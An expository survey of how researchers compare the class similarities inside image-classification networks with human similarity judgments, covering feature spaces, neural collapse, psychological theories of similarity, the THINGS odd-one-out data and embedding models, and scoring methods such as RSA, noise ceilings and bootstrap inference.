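# Comparing the class similarities of vision networks with human similarity judgments

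## What it means to compare a network's classes with human similarity

An image classifier is a program that sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes, such as beagle, fern or fire engine. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which process an image through a series of simple arithmetic steps, or layers. Training adjusts the numerical settings of these layers using labelled examples. Before choosing a class, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, and some classes end up with more similar lists than others. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers compare these similarities with people's similarity judgments. Some want to know whether networks can serve as models of human perception. Others hope that networks will learn new tasks better if their features are organised more as people organise the world.

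### From image to features to class scores

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes a classification network in two parts. All the layers but the last compute a function h, which turns an image x into a list of numbers h(x). The last layer multiplies that list by a table of weights W, with one row per class, and adds a constant b for each class. The result, Wh(x) + b, contains one raw score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the network's answer. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

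The list h(x) is the image's representation, or feature vector, and the layer that produces it is the penultimate layer. The length of h(x) depends on the network's design. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2017) compared people with four classifiers whose representations ranged from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. Every layer produces its own representation, but most comparisons with people use the one from the penultimate layer.

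The numbers in an image's list can be used as coordinates, so that each image is a point in a space and nearby points are images with similar features. Peterson and colleagues measured closeness by the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used cosine similarity, which first scales both lists so that their points are equally far from the origin and only their direction counts. With either measure, the network's similarity matrix is the table of values for all pairs of images.

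One way to compare classes is to average the feature vectors of each class's images, such as all the dogs or all the lizards, and compare the averages. Another is to compare the rows of W without using any images, since each row is the direction in which features must point to raise that class's logit. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) compares the rows of W for ten classifiers of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection with 1,000 classes, and averages the ten resulting tables. The nearest neighbours of "hen" were birds, those of "holster" were weapons, and those of "coral reef" were other marine life.

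### What the training loss leaves open

Training does not directly reward networks for matching human similarity judgments. Each training image comes with a target that has a one for the correct class and a zero for every other, and training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The wrong classes affect the loss only through the total in the softmax, so swapping the logits of any two of them leaves it unchanged. If a network shown a photograph of a dog ranks "lizard" second, swapping that logit with the one for "fern" would put "fern" second without changing the loss. Muttenthaler and colleagues observe that the penultimate layer has to make the classes separable, but that beyond this they "could be arranged in any fashion". The objective does not directly pull tabby cats closer to other cats than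 to raccoons.

Suppose a network has two features, one for animal-like outlines and one for greenness, and the class averages are (0.9, 0.1) for dog, (0.7, 0.3) for lizard and (0.1, 0.9) for fern. The cosine similarity is 0.96 between lizard and dog and 0.49 between lizard and fern. If we multiply the second feature by ten for every image and divide the matching column of W by ten, all the logits stay the same. But the similarity between lizard and dog falls to 0.88, and the similarity between lizard and fern rises to 0.98.

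*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out the general case for two-layer linear networks. Applying any invertible matrix to the hidden features and undoing it in the readout can change the distances between items without changing the input-output function. Braun and colleagues could choose weights that solved a task perfectly while the hidden representations of its items formed the outline of an elephant. But when they required the weights to be as small as possible, or the network to keep working under random jitter in its weights, the data and the task fixed the similarity structure. Standard training penalises large weights, so the similarity structure of real classifiers is probably less arbitrary than the elephant example suggests.

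Long training may even erase the relations between classes. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks on seven datasets, continuing long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The class averages, measured from their common centre, moved towards equal lengths and equal angles, with the cosine between any two of C classes approaching −1/(C−1). For 1,000 classes, that is about −0.001 for every pair. In this limit, which they named neural collapse, all off-diagonal entries of the similarity matrix are equal, so dog is exactly as far from lizard as from fern.

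Real networks stop short of the limit, and the variation that remains carries information about the images. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. A network trained on the five labels collapsed the images into five clusters. Within each cluster, however, the two original classes were separated clearly enough for an automatic clustering method to recover all ten, and a classifier built on the recovered labels was right on 93% of test images. The training labels never distinguished airplanes from dogs, so that separation came from the images themselves. The experiment shows that differences between classes survive, not that similar classes end up close together. It is still consistent with Muttenthaler and colleagues'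 explanation of why networks place related classes near each other, which is that related classes look alike and networks have built-in tendencies to map similar-looking inputs to similar features.

So class relations in a network are a by-product. They may resemble the human ones, and nothing in the loss guarantees it.

### Why a sensible-looking plot is weak evidence

The quickest way to check is to plot the data and look. The usual tool is t-SNE, which reduces thousands of coordinates to two while trying to keep each point's close neighbours close. It does show clusters when the data contain well-separated ones, but Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a perfectly clustered plot can also come from data with almost no clustering. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, so one can inflate the distances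 until all the points are nearly equidistant without altering the plot. Because this preserves the order of the distances, the plot may correctly show which class is nearest but badly misrepresent how much nearer it is.

t-SNE plots are even less reliable when the points are close to equidistant. t-SNE can produce any of its possible plots from such data, and Bergam and colleagues got strikingly different plots from 200 equidistant points by changing the distances by about one per cent. Neural collapse also makes class averages equidistant, so an attractive map of the classes in a heavily trained network could depend on very small differences in distance.

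Tree diagrams also have a weakness. The usual procedure repeatedly joins the two closest items or groups until all the items are connected, so it produces a tree even from random numbers.

The viewer then decides what the groups mean. *SEMASIA* (2026) describes animals and vehicles forming two clearly delineated groups in CIFAR-10 representations, in t-SNE plots with a colour for each class. Both the colours and the words "animal" and "vehicle" come from labels the researchers already had. If birds had appeared beside airplanes, viewers could have named that group too. The tidy bird and weapon trees of Bersch and colleagues call for similar caution, because a network's class distances can resemble a taxonomy in places without being interchangeable with one. In their own experiments on how recognition suffers when an object appears against an unrelated background, distances taken from classifiers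 gave one pattern, while distances taken from WordNet, a hierarchical dictionary, gave qualitatively different ones.

One remedy is to use shuffled classes as a control. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) does this with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 official groups. If a classifier's mistakes follow the official hierarchy, they should concentrate at particular levels of the tree, giving low entropy (a measure of spread). The true tree scored 0.576, against an average of 0.632 for 1,000 trees with the classes shuffled, which rules out luck. But the test only checks whether the network's errors follow a grouping the dataset's designers chose. It doesn't measure how alike any two classes should be.

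Human judgments fill that gap because they provide a value for each pair of images, come from people who know nothing about the network, and can differ from the network's similarities. Peterson and colleagues drew the same kinds of plot and tree for a set of animal photographs from people's ratings and from the best-matching network. The human versions showed distinct clusters and an intuitive taxonomy, both of which were missing from the network's versions. A reader who saw only the network's versions would have had little way of knowing what was missing.

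### Similarity as psychologists treat it

Psychologists cannot observe mental representations directly, so they infer them from behaviour, and they have long used similarity judgments to do this. The view of representations as points in a space owes most to Roger Shepard. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) recounts how, from the 1960s on, Shepard developed multidimensional scaling, which uses people's similarity judgments to position items so that similar ones lie close together. With Susan Chipman, Shepard also proposed comparing two systems by their patterns of relations instead of item by item. This makes it possible to compare people with networks, because both yield a similarity matrix even though a neuron in a brain has no counterpart among a network's features. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) builds on this idea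 by correlating the entries of two such matrices.

Amos Tversky thought the spatial picture of similarity rested on false assumptions. Distance is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that human similarity breaks the first rule and probably the second. Of 69 students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse, and separate groups who rated similarity also judged a less prominent country more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. Against the second rule, he pointed out that Jamaica is like Cuba in geography and Cuba was like Russia in politics, yet Jamaica and Russia are hardly alike.

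The judgments also depended on context. When people were asked whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden's share fell to 14% and Hungary's rose to 60%, because the new option made a different grouping of the countries stand out.

Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, represents two objects as sets of features, A and B. Their similarity is θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A), where f measures how salient a set of features is and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features increase similarity, and features that only one object has reduce it. If α exceeds β, the distinctive features of the first-named object count for more, which produces the asymmetry. The weights can also depend on the question, with shared features counting for more in judgments of similarity and distinctive features counting for more in judgments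 of difference. When Tversky asked one group which of two pairs was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70% also chose the Germanys, a well-known pair with many shared features and many distinctive ones.

Inner products and cosines are symmetric, so no score of that kind can reproduce an asymmetric human judgment. Experimenters can largely avoid this problem by asking how similar two things are to each other, because the contrast model itself predicts symmetry for that question. Tversky also granted that symmetry is often a useful approximation. The effects of context are harder to avoid. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two, so the third image acts as context for comparing the other pair. A standard network assigns each image one fixed point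 regardless of which other images are shown.

In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) used data that include triplets of images judged in the presence of a fourth. For instance, when people saw a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe alongside a deer, they chose the canoe as the odd one out, whereas a model with fixed similarities grouped the two vehicles and rejected the dog. Letting the fourth image change the weight of the features raised accuracy by up to 15%. Born and colleagues drew the idea from cognitive theories of similarity, including Tversky's. They also cite Robert Nosofsky, who showed in 1986 that distances can match human judgments very well if each dimension gets a weight suited to the context. Spatial models can therefore meet Tversky's objections if their weights change with context.

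The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more radical complaint in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972), arguing that calling two things similar means almost nothing until one specifies in what respects. At an airport, a spectator may group the luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. Counting shared properties doesn't help either. If any collection of things counts as a property, then in a world of n things every pair shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so all pairs are equally similar. The classes in a fully collapsed network are also equally similar to one another. In both cases, one pair can be closer than another only if some features are weighted more than others. Later writers have replied that context determines the weights, and that similarity is well defined once the context is fixed.

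That reply limits the comparison with networks, because "human similarity" can then only mean the answers that particular people gave to a particular question about particular images. A network may match one set of answers and miss another. Researchers can still measure how closely the distances in an unmodified network agree with people's answers, and how much the agreement improves after they fit a linear transform, a fixed stretching and mixing of the features, to those answers. It is harder to say what either result would prove. The lizard moved from being near the dog to being near the fern without changing the classifier's output, so a poor raw match need not mean that the network lacks the information, and a good match after fitting need not mean that the network uses the structure the fit brings out.

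## Collecting human similarity judgments

Researchers have used four tasks to build human similarity matrices. People rate the similarity of two images on a scale, arrange many images on a screen by similarity, pick the odd one out of three, or choose the images most like a given one. The choice of task limits how many images a study can cover and how finely it can distinguish degrees of similarity.

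### Ratings and arrangements

Peterson and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays for small online tasks, to rate the similarity of pairs of photographs from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). They used six sets of 120 images: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. A set of n images contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so each set had 7,140. Each pair received ten ratings, for a total of 71,400 per set and 428,400 overall, from more than 1,200 people.

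Ratings are easy to use, because the average of the ten scores is the entry in the similarity matrix. Five of the six sets hold only one kind of thing, so most of these ratings concern fine distinctions. But people use scales differently, and one person may give a 7 where another gives a 4. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of images. Collecting ten ratings for every pair of the 1,854 classes in the largest odd-one-out dataset would take more than 17 million answers.

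Arranging images is faster because each layout gives many distances at once. People drag photographs around a screen and put similar ones close together. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* describes sessions that used this multi-arrangement method with 92 images. On the first trial, participants arranged all 92 in a circular arena. The program then repeatedly selected smaller groups for which the evidence about dissimilarity was still weak, and the participant arranged each group afresh. In an hour, people completed 22 trials on average, with about 16 images in each trial after the first. A layout of 16 images gives 120 distances, so one person can supply a whole similarity matrix.

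*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) describes two datasets of this kind that recur in comparisons with networks. Cichy and colleagues had 20 people arrange 118 photographs from ImageNet. King and colleagues also had 20 participants and used two sets of 144 photographs, each with three photographs per category for 48 object categories.

The method's weakness is that a screen has only two dimensions. *SOLID*, an image database built with a similar procedure, acknowledges the criticism that arrangements limit the number of dimensions. At most three points on a plane can all be equally far from one another, so someone who finds four objects equally dissimilar cannot arrange them to show it. Arranging small groups separately eases the problem, because each layout can use different dimensions.

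### Choices instead of distances

In the odd-one-out task, people see three photographs without captions and reject one, which amounts to choosing the other two as the most similar pair. They don't have to use scales or distances. The largest collection of such choices uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 classes of nameable objects. The first release had 1.46 million choices from 5,301 people. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) extended it to 4.70 million from 12,340 people in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. They had collected 5.52 million, but dropped about 15% because some workers answered too fast or too repetitively, or gave inconsistent ages.

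In *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, Roads and Love (2020) showed people a query image surrounded by eight others in a grid. People clicked on the image most similar to the query, then on the second most similar. The first choice ranks above seven images and the second above the remaining six, so each trial yields 13 comparisons. The median trial took 8.3 seconds, against 2.8 seconds for a THINGS triplet, which yields two comparisons. The grid therefore yields about twice as many comparisons per second, although the 13 from each trial are not independent.

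Roads and Love covered all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set with 384,277 trials from 5,572 people. A model fitted to the answers so far picked the trials likely to be most informative, mainly by surrounding a query image with images it already placed nearby. Random trials would have been less useful, because nine random images might include a fire engine, a banana, a squid and a tiara, and people's answers would be close to arbitrary. Picking trials this way gathers more data on fine distinctions, but if the model has put an image in the wrong neighbourhood, later trials may keep comparing it with the wrong images. Roads and Love therefore added trials that mixed supposed neighbours with distant images. Their model of 1,000 images, one per class, stabilised as data came in, but the model of all 50,000 had not yet done so.

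Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) argue for triplets over queries in *VICE*, which introduces a method described below. They suspect that a query draws attention to its most prominent feature, and that people then look for the image with the most of that feature. A triplet has no such reference point, and it is hard to find one feature that settles all three pairs. They present this as speculation and did not test it.

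The wording of the instructions also matters. THINGS participants were told to focus on the object, but not what should make it the odd one out. Other studies use narrower instructions. In *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database*, which covers 1,200 images, participants were told to judge visual similarity and ignore category and function. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026) used triplets of 190 THINGS objects with three sets of instructions, one about appearance, one about use and meaning, and one about where objects occur together. The main THINGS data mix such considerations in whatever proportions participants favoured.

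### Filling in the missing triplets

The 1,854 classes form 1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852 / 6, or about 1.06 billion, possible triplets, and the 4.7 million choices cover about 0.4% of them. The choices cover pairs of classes much better. Each triplet contains three of the roughly 1.7 million pairs, so each pair came up eight times on average.

One could therefore measure a pair's similarity directly, as the share of its eight or so triplets in which people kept the two objects together. With only eight answers, this estimate is rough. If the true share is one third, its standard error is √(⅓ × ⅔ / 8), or about 0.17. A model can give a better estimate by pooling evidence across objects, since choices about horses and buses also carry information about donkeys and trams.

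The standard model is SPoSE, short for sparse positive similarity embedding, which Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*. An embedding gives every object a list of numbers, one per dimension. SPoSE starts with 90 random numbers for each object and never lets any of them fall below zero. The similarity of objects i and j is the inner product of their lists, Sᵢⱼ = Σ xᵢf xⱼf, where f runs over the dimensions. The probability that people pair i with j when k is the third object is

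exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

Suppose the only dimensions are animals, vehicles and redness. A ladybird has the values (1.5, 0, 1), a horse (1.5, 0, 0) and a fire engine (0, 1.5, 1). The similarity is 2.25 for ladybird and horse, 1 for ladybird and fire engine, and 0 for horse and fire engine. Exponentiating gives 9.49, 2.72 and 1, so the model predicts that 72% of people will pair the ladybird with the horse and 21% will pair it with the fire engine. If we replace the horse with a grey filing cabinet, which has the values (0, 0, 0), the model predicts that 58% will pair the ladybird with the fire engine, because redness is now the only dimension any two of the objects share. The third object can change the choice even though the similarities stay fixed, whereas the context-dependent models mentioned earlier let the similarities change too.

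Fitting means adjusting all the numbers to minimise

−Σ log p(chosen pair) + λ Σ xᵢf.

The first sum runs over the human choices and gets smaller as the model gives them higher probability. The second adds up every number in the embedding, so a number stays above zero only if it improves the predictions enough to offset what it adds to this sum. Zheng and colleagues set λ, the weight on the second sum, by checking predictions on the 10% of choices they had kept out of the fitting.

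The penalty also merges duplicate dimensions. If two dimensions have the same value xᵢ for every object i, together they add 2xᵢxⱼ to the similarity of objects i and j. A single dimension with the values √2·xᵢ adds the same amount to the similarity, but object i adds 1.41xᵢ to the penalty instead of 2xᵢ. Many of the 90 dimensions therefore shrink almost to zero. Zheng and colleagues discarded those and kept 49. The median object had values above zero on 14 of the 49.

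The two constraints also make the dimensions easier to name. Rotating all the points together leaves every inner product unchanged, so without constraints the axes could point anywhere. The ban on negative numbers rules out most rotations and stops one dimension from cancelling another. The penalty favours axes on which most objects have a value of zero. To name a dimension, researchers look at the objects with the highest values on it. These were animals or food on some dimensions, things made of metal or wood on others, and red things on one.

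The names of the dimensions are interpretations. Zheng and colleagues checked them against properties that other people had listed for the same objects, such as "made of metal". The listed properties predicted the dimensions with a median correlation of 0.58, which supports the names but doesn't show that they are exact. When the team refitted the model from different random starting points, about 39 of the roughly 49 dimensions had a close match in any other run.

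VICE, or variational interpretable concept embeddings, is meant to give more stable results. It estimates a mean and a standard deviation for every value in the embedding, to record how certain each one is. Instead of SPoSE's penalty, which pulls all values towards zero, VICE assumes a mixture of two bell curves, a narrow one at zero for dimensions that do not apply to an object and a wide one for those that do. It then keeps a dimension only if more than five objects each have at least a 95% probability of a value above zero.

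On the first THINGS release, this made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 63.8% for VICE and 63.7% for SPoSE. But across 20 random starts, 87% of VICE's dimensions recurred reliably, compared with 81% of SPoSE's. With only 5% of the training data, VICE did much better than SPoSE, which did little better than guessing. That matters for ordinary psychology experiments, which are far smaller than THINGS.

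Neither method determines how many dimensions people use. SPoSE found 49 dimensions in the first release and 66 in the full dataset, where it separated "green" from "plant-related", for instance. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) used a variational method and found 68 in the same 4.7 million choices. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) reached 63.97% accuracy with only 35 dimensions, compared with 64.12% for SPoSE's 66. Since 35 and 66 dimensions predict people's choices almost equally well, the count depends heavily on the method.

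There is better evidence that the models fill in missing similarities correctly. Zheng and colleagues chose 48 objects from 48 different categories and collected answers to all 17,296 possible triplets. They then refitted SPoSE without any triplet that contained two of these objects, so the model had to infer their similarities from the other triplets. Its predictions correlated at 0.90 with the similarities computed from the complete data. But no two of the 48 objects came from similar categories, so the test is weak evidence of how well the model would rank the similarities between, say, different birds.

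### The noise ceiling

An accuracy of 64% is better than it sounds, because people do not always agree on the odd one out in a triplet. The candelabra is the obvious choice when the other two items are a cat and a dog, but there is no obvious choice among a knife, a table and a candelabra. When people disagree, a model that gives one answer must contradict some of them.

To measure the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting people's answers, the THINGS researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets. A model does best on a triplet by giving the most common answer. If people's answers split 20%, 30% and 50%, its accuracy is at most 50%, and if they split 10%, 80% and 10%, at most 80%. The average of those two maximums is 65%. The average for the real triplets is called the noise ceiling, which Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues give as 67.22%, plus or minus 1.04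 percentage points.

The estimate is probably slightly too high because, with only 25 answers, one option can get ahead by chance. If everyone chose at random, the most common answer would get about 43% of the votes on average, instead of 33%.

A raw score is easier to read after rescaling, so that chance becomes 0 and the ceiling becomes 1:

rescaled score = (accuracy − 1/3) / (ceiling − 1/3).

For a model with 61% accuracy, this gives (0.610 − 0.333) / (0.672 − 0.333), or about 0.82. Dividing 61% by 67.22% would give 0.91, but on that scale random guessing would score 0.50.

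The rescaled score depends on the ceiling. Hebart and colleagues later estimated ceilings of 68.91% for the original repeated triplets, and 68.74% and 67.67% for two newer sets. With a ceiling of 68.91%, the 61% model's score drops from 0.82 to 0.78. Small differences between rescaled scores from different papers may therefore come from the ceilings rather than the models.

### What the choices leave out

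Random triplets mostly test broad categories. If animals made up a tenth of the classes, only one triplet in a thousand would contain three animals. Any two animals would appear together in about eight triplets, and on average fewer than one of those would include a third animal. When the third object is a truck or a chair, most people will pair the animals, and their choice does not show whether they consider a lizard more like a frog or a dog. Muttenthaler and colleagues wrote in 2023 that choices in THINGS mainly reflect superordinate categories such as animal or food. Separating these groups can account for much of a network's score, even if the network gets the order of similarities within them wrong.

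Increasing SPoSE's data from 1.46 to 4.70 million choices left its overall accuracy at about 64%, but improved its predictions of similarity within categories on seven of eight independent datasets. Asking people directly about similarity within categories is more efficient. In *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories* (2026), 306 students judged pairs of images within 36 categories, such as apples, backpacks and butterflies, with 13 images in each. The later Levels dataset was designed to combine broad and fine comparisons.

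A second gap is that the THINGS choices use only one photograph per class, although the database has at least 12 for each. If the apple in the photograph is red, people may pair it with a fire engine because both are red, which would not apply to a green apple. The data therefore cannot separate the similarity of two classes from the similarity of two particular photographs. SPoSE and VICE also cannot predict choices about a new photograph of the same class, because they learn a list of numbers for each image in the data and never process the image itself.

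Finally, pooling the choices hides differences between people. When Hebart and colleagues showed the same person a triplet twice, they estimated a ceiling of 86%, compared with about 68% when different people answered. The repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later, so some participants may have remembered their first answer. Even so, much of the apparent noise in the pooled data is probably real disagreement. If half the population pairs the ladybird with the horse and the other half pairs it with the fire engine, a pooled model predicts an even split, which matches neither group.

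The dataset has too few choices per person to fit a separate model for each participant. The 12,340 participants made about 380 choices each, covering fewer than 1,200 of the 1.7 million pairs. The participants in the first release were also all workers in the United States, and Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues note that a chef, for example, might group foods differently. Arrangements do produce a separate matrix for each person, but for far fewer images. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* used arrangements for ten categories of four images each and found that people differed in which members of a category they saw as alike.

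## Measuring a network's class similarities and scoring the match

To compare a network with people, researchers run it on a set of photographs, record the features of one layer and compute a similarity matrix from them. They then score the matrix against human judgments, either by RSA or on the odd-one-out task. Each step allows several reasonable choices, which can lead to different scores.

### From photographs to a similarity matrix

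The photographs are usually the ones that people judged, and they may not be new to the network. For example, the photographs used by Cichy and colleagues come from ImageNet, so an ImageNet classifier may have trained on some of them, which could have pulled the features of those photographs towards their class averages.

The next step is to choose a layer. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues checked several depths in a few networks and found that later layers generally matched people best, so they focused on the penultimate layer and the logits. The logits consistently matched better in networks trained with plain cross-entropy, but the penultimate layer often matched better in networks trained with other objectives, including cross-entropy with extra regularisation.

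The logits cannot contain more information than the penultimate layer, because the network computes them from it. In 16 networks trained with plain cross-entropy, new classifiers for 12 other image datasets almost always worked better when trained on the penultimate layer than on the logits. So the logits' advantage must come from how they arrange the images. One possible reason is that scaling up a feature and scaling down the matching column of W by the same factor changes the similarities in the penultimate layer but not those between logits. This is also true under other training objectives, so it can't be the whole explanation.

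Researchers must also choose whether to represent each class by one photograph or several. Muttenthaler and colleagues used the single photograph of each class that people saw. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, averaged the features of all the THINGS photographs of each class, with a mean of about 14 photographs per class. Averaging gives a better estimate for the class because it reduces the influence of any one picture's colour or background, but it matches the human task less closely because people judged one particular picture.

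The next choice is the similarity measure. For two feature vectors x and y, the inner product (or dot product) is x·y = Σ xₖyₖ, and the cosine is x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), where ‖x‖ is the length of x. A third common measure, the Pearson correlation, is the cosine computed after subtracting each vector's mean from its entries.

For x = (3, 2, 1) and y = (1, 2, 3), the dot product is 10, the cosine is 0.71 and the Pearson correlation is −1. Doubling x doubles the dot product and leaves the other two unchanged. Adding ten to every entry of both original vectors raises the cosine to 0.99, while the Pearson correlation stays at −1.

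Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the cosine nearly always gave odd-one-out accuracies at least as high as the dot product's. For RSA they used Pearson correlations, and many other researchers use one minus the Pearson correlation as a dissimilarity. Pearson correlations have an advantage over cosines for logits, because adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes the cosines but not the Pearson correlations or the class probabilities.

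### Two scores for the same matrix

RSA lists the entries above the diagonal of the network's matrix and of the human matrix in the same order and correlates the two lists. It leaves out the diagonal because every image is perfectly similar to itself in both. The usual choice is the Spearman correlation, which replaces the values in each list by their ranks. With m pairs and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [m(m² − 1)],

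where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend ranks because researchers seldom have grounds to assume a straight-line relationship between two sets of dissimilarities. A step from 8 to 9 on a rating scale, for instance, need not correspond to any fixed step in cosine.

Spearman's correlation can mislead when one matrix contains many ties. For example, a model that consists only of category labels gives every pair of animals the same similarity. When Nili and colleagues simulated brain data from a known matrix, two such models scored higher than the true one on Spearman's correlation, while the true one scored highest on Kendall's τ_A. Kendall's τ_A counts how often two matrices put the same two entries in the same order, subtracts the cases where the orders are opposite, and adds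 nothing for ties. Exact ties are rare among a network's cosines, so ties matter mainly when researchers compare a network with a set of category labels.

To calculate odd-one-out accuracy, the researcher computes the cosine similarity of each pair of images in a triplet. The image outside the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. Accuracy is the share of triplets in which people chose the same image.

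Suppose people have rated four classes for similarity, and a network has produced these cosines:

| Pair | Human rating | Human rank | Network cosine | Network rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 9 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| dog–lizard | 6 | 2 | 0.40 | 3 |
| cat–lizard | 5 | 3 | 0.35 | 4 |
| lizard–fern | 3 | 4 | 0.55 | 2 |
| cat–fern | 2 | 5 | 0.20 | 5 |
| dog–fern | 1 | 6 | 0.15 | 6 |

The squared rank differences are 1, 1 and 4 for the three pairs that moved, so ρ = 1 − 36/210, or 0.83, which looks like a good match. The four classes also form four triplets, and we can assume that people would keep the highest-rated pair together in each. The network's choice matches theirs in the two triplets that contain both dog and cat. In the other two, it pairs the lizard with the fern, leaving the dog or the cat as the odd one out. Its odd-one-out accuracy is therefore 50%, compared with 33% for random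 guessing.

Conversely, a second network gets all four triplets right but has a Spearman correlation of only 0.60. Its cosines are 0.80 for dog–cat, 0.60 for cat–lizard, 0.50 for cat–fern, 0.40 for dog–lizard, 0.30 for dog–fern and 0.20 for lizard–fern.

The scores differ because RSA depends on the whole ordering of pairs, including the order of pairs with no image in common, such as dog–lizard and cat–fern, which never appear in the same triplet. Odd-one-out accuracy depends only on the closest pair in each triplet. In the first network, one misplaced pair moves three entries by a rank or two, but it determines the answer in both triplets that contain it. The second network has the wrong order among the less similar pairs, which doesn't lower its triplet accuracy.

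With a broad image set, much of the RSA score comes from pairs that hardly anyone would call alike. If the images fall into ten equal categories, about nine in ten pairs contain images from different categories, so RSA depends heavily on comparisons such as whether a fern is more like a truck than a lizard is like a chair. Neither score reflects the size of the gaps between similarities, so a network that puts one pair ahead by 0.001 scores the same as one that puts it ahead by 0.5. The scores also don't show which features produce the agreement, as Mahner and colleagues point out for RSA.

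Researchers can also apply RSA to the THINGS choices, but they first need a complete human matrix. Mehta and Bonner computed one from the 66-dimensional SPoSE embedding, so it is based on a model of people's answers and includes any errors in that model.

With large image sets, the two kinds of score are usually correlated. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared every pair of their networks by how often the two made the same odd-one-out choice and by linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is closely related to RSA. Linear CKA subtracts each feature's average across the images, computes the dot product for every pair of images, and takes the cosine between the two networks' resulting matrices. Pairs with a higher CKA generally made more of the same choices.

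### Luck in the choice of layer and images

A researcher who tries every layer and reports the best score will overstate the match, because the best score is partly due to chance. Suppose seven layers all have a true correlation of 0.30 with human judgments, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of the seven will then score about 0.33 on average. In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because the errors for layers of the same network tend to be in the same direction on the same images. But it is larger for networks with more layers to choose from, which makes comparisons between designs unfair. The inflation becomes visible when the chosen layer's score drops on new images.

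The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of images and report its score on another. Mehta and Bonner used 370 THINGS classes to choose a layer and the other 1,484 to score it, and they kept all the photographs of a class in the same set. For their ImageNet classifiers, Muttenthaler and colleagues instead reported whichever of the penultimate layer and the logits did better on the human choices. With only two candidates and 1,854 images, this probably added little to the scores.

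Separate images remove the bias, but the choice of layer still adds some randomness. Mehta and Bonner trained three copies of their standard 1,000-class network from different random starting weights. The selected layer was later in one copy than in the others, which spread out their scores against human judgments. The published confidence intervals treat the chosen layer as fixed, so they leave out this variation.

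A more common mistake is to treat every pair as independent evidence. The 1,484 classes form 1,100,386 pairs, and each class belongs to 1,483 of them. If the features for "lizard" are unusual, all 1,483 of its similarities shift together. The textbook standard error of a correlation based on 1.1 million independent pairs is about 0.001. If the evidence were closer to 1,484 independent observations, the standard error would be about 0.026, and many differences between networks would no longer look decisive. Triplets overlap in the same way, since each THINGS class appears in about 7,600 of the 4.7 million judged triplets.

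The four-class example shows how much a single image can affect the score. Removing either the fern or the lizard raises the first network's Spearman correlation to 1, while removing either the dog or the cat lowers it to 0.5.

The usual remedy is a bootstrap over images, which imitates repeating the study with new ones. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, confirmed in simulations that it gives a good estimate of how much the score would vary. For n images, it works as follows:

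1. Draw n images at random from the set, allowing repeats.
2. Rebuild both similarity matrices for that draw.
3. Delete any entry that compares an image with a copy of itself, and compute the score.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Step 3 matters because a copy is perfectly similar to its original in both matrices, which would inflate the agreement. With n classes, about one pair in n consists of a copy and its original, which is 5% of pairs for 20 classes but only about 0.07% for 1,484. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* avoids copies by drawing 90% of the images without repeats. For a simple average, such draws vary only a third as much as new samples would, so their spread must be scaled up before it can serve as a standard error.

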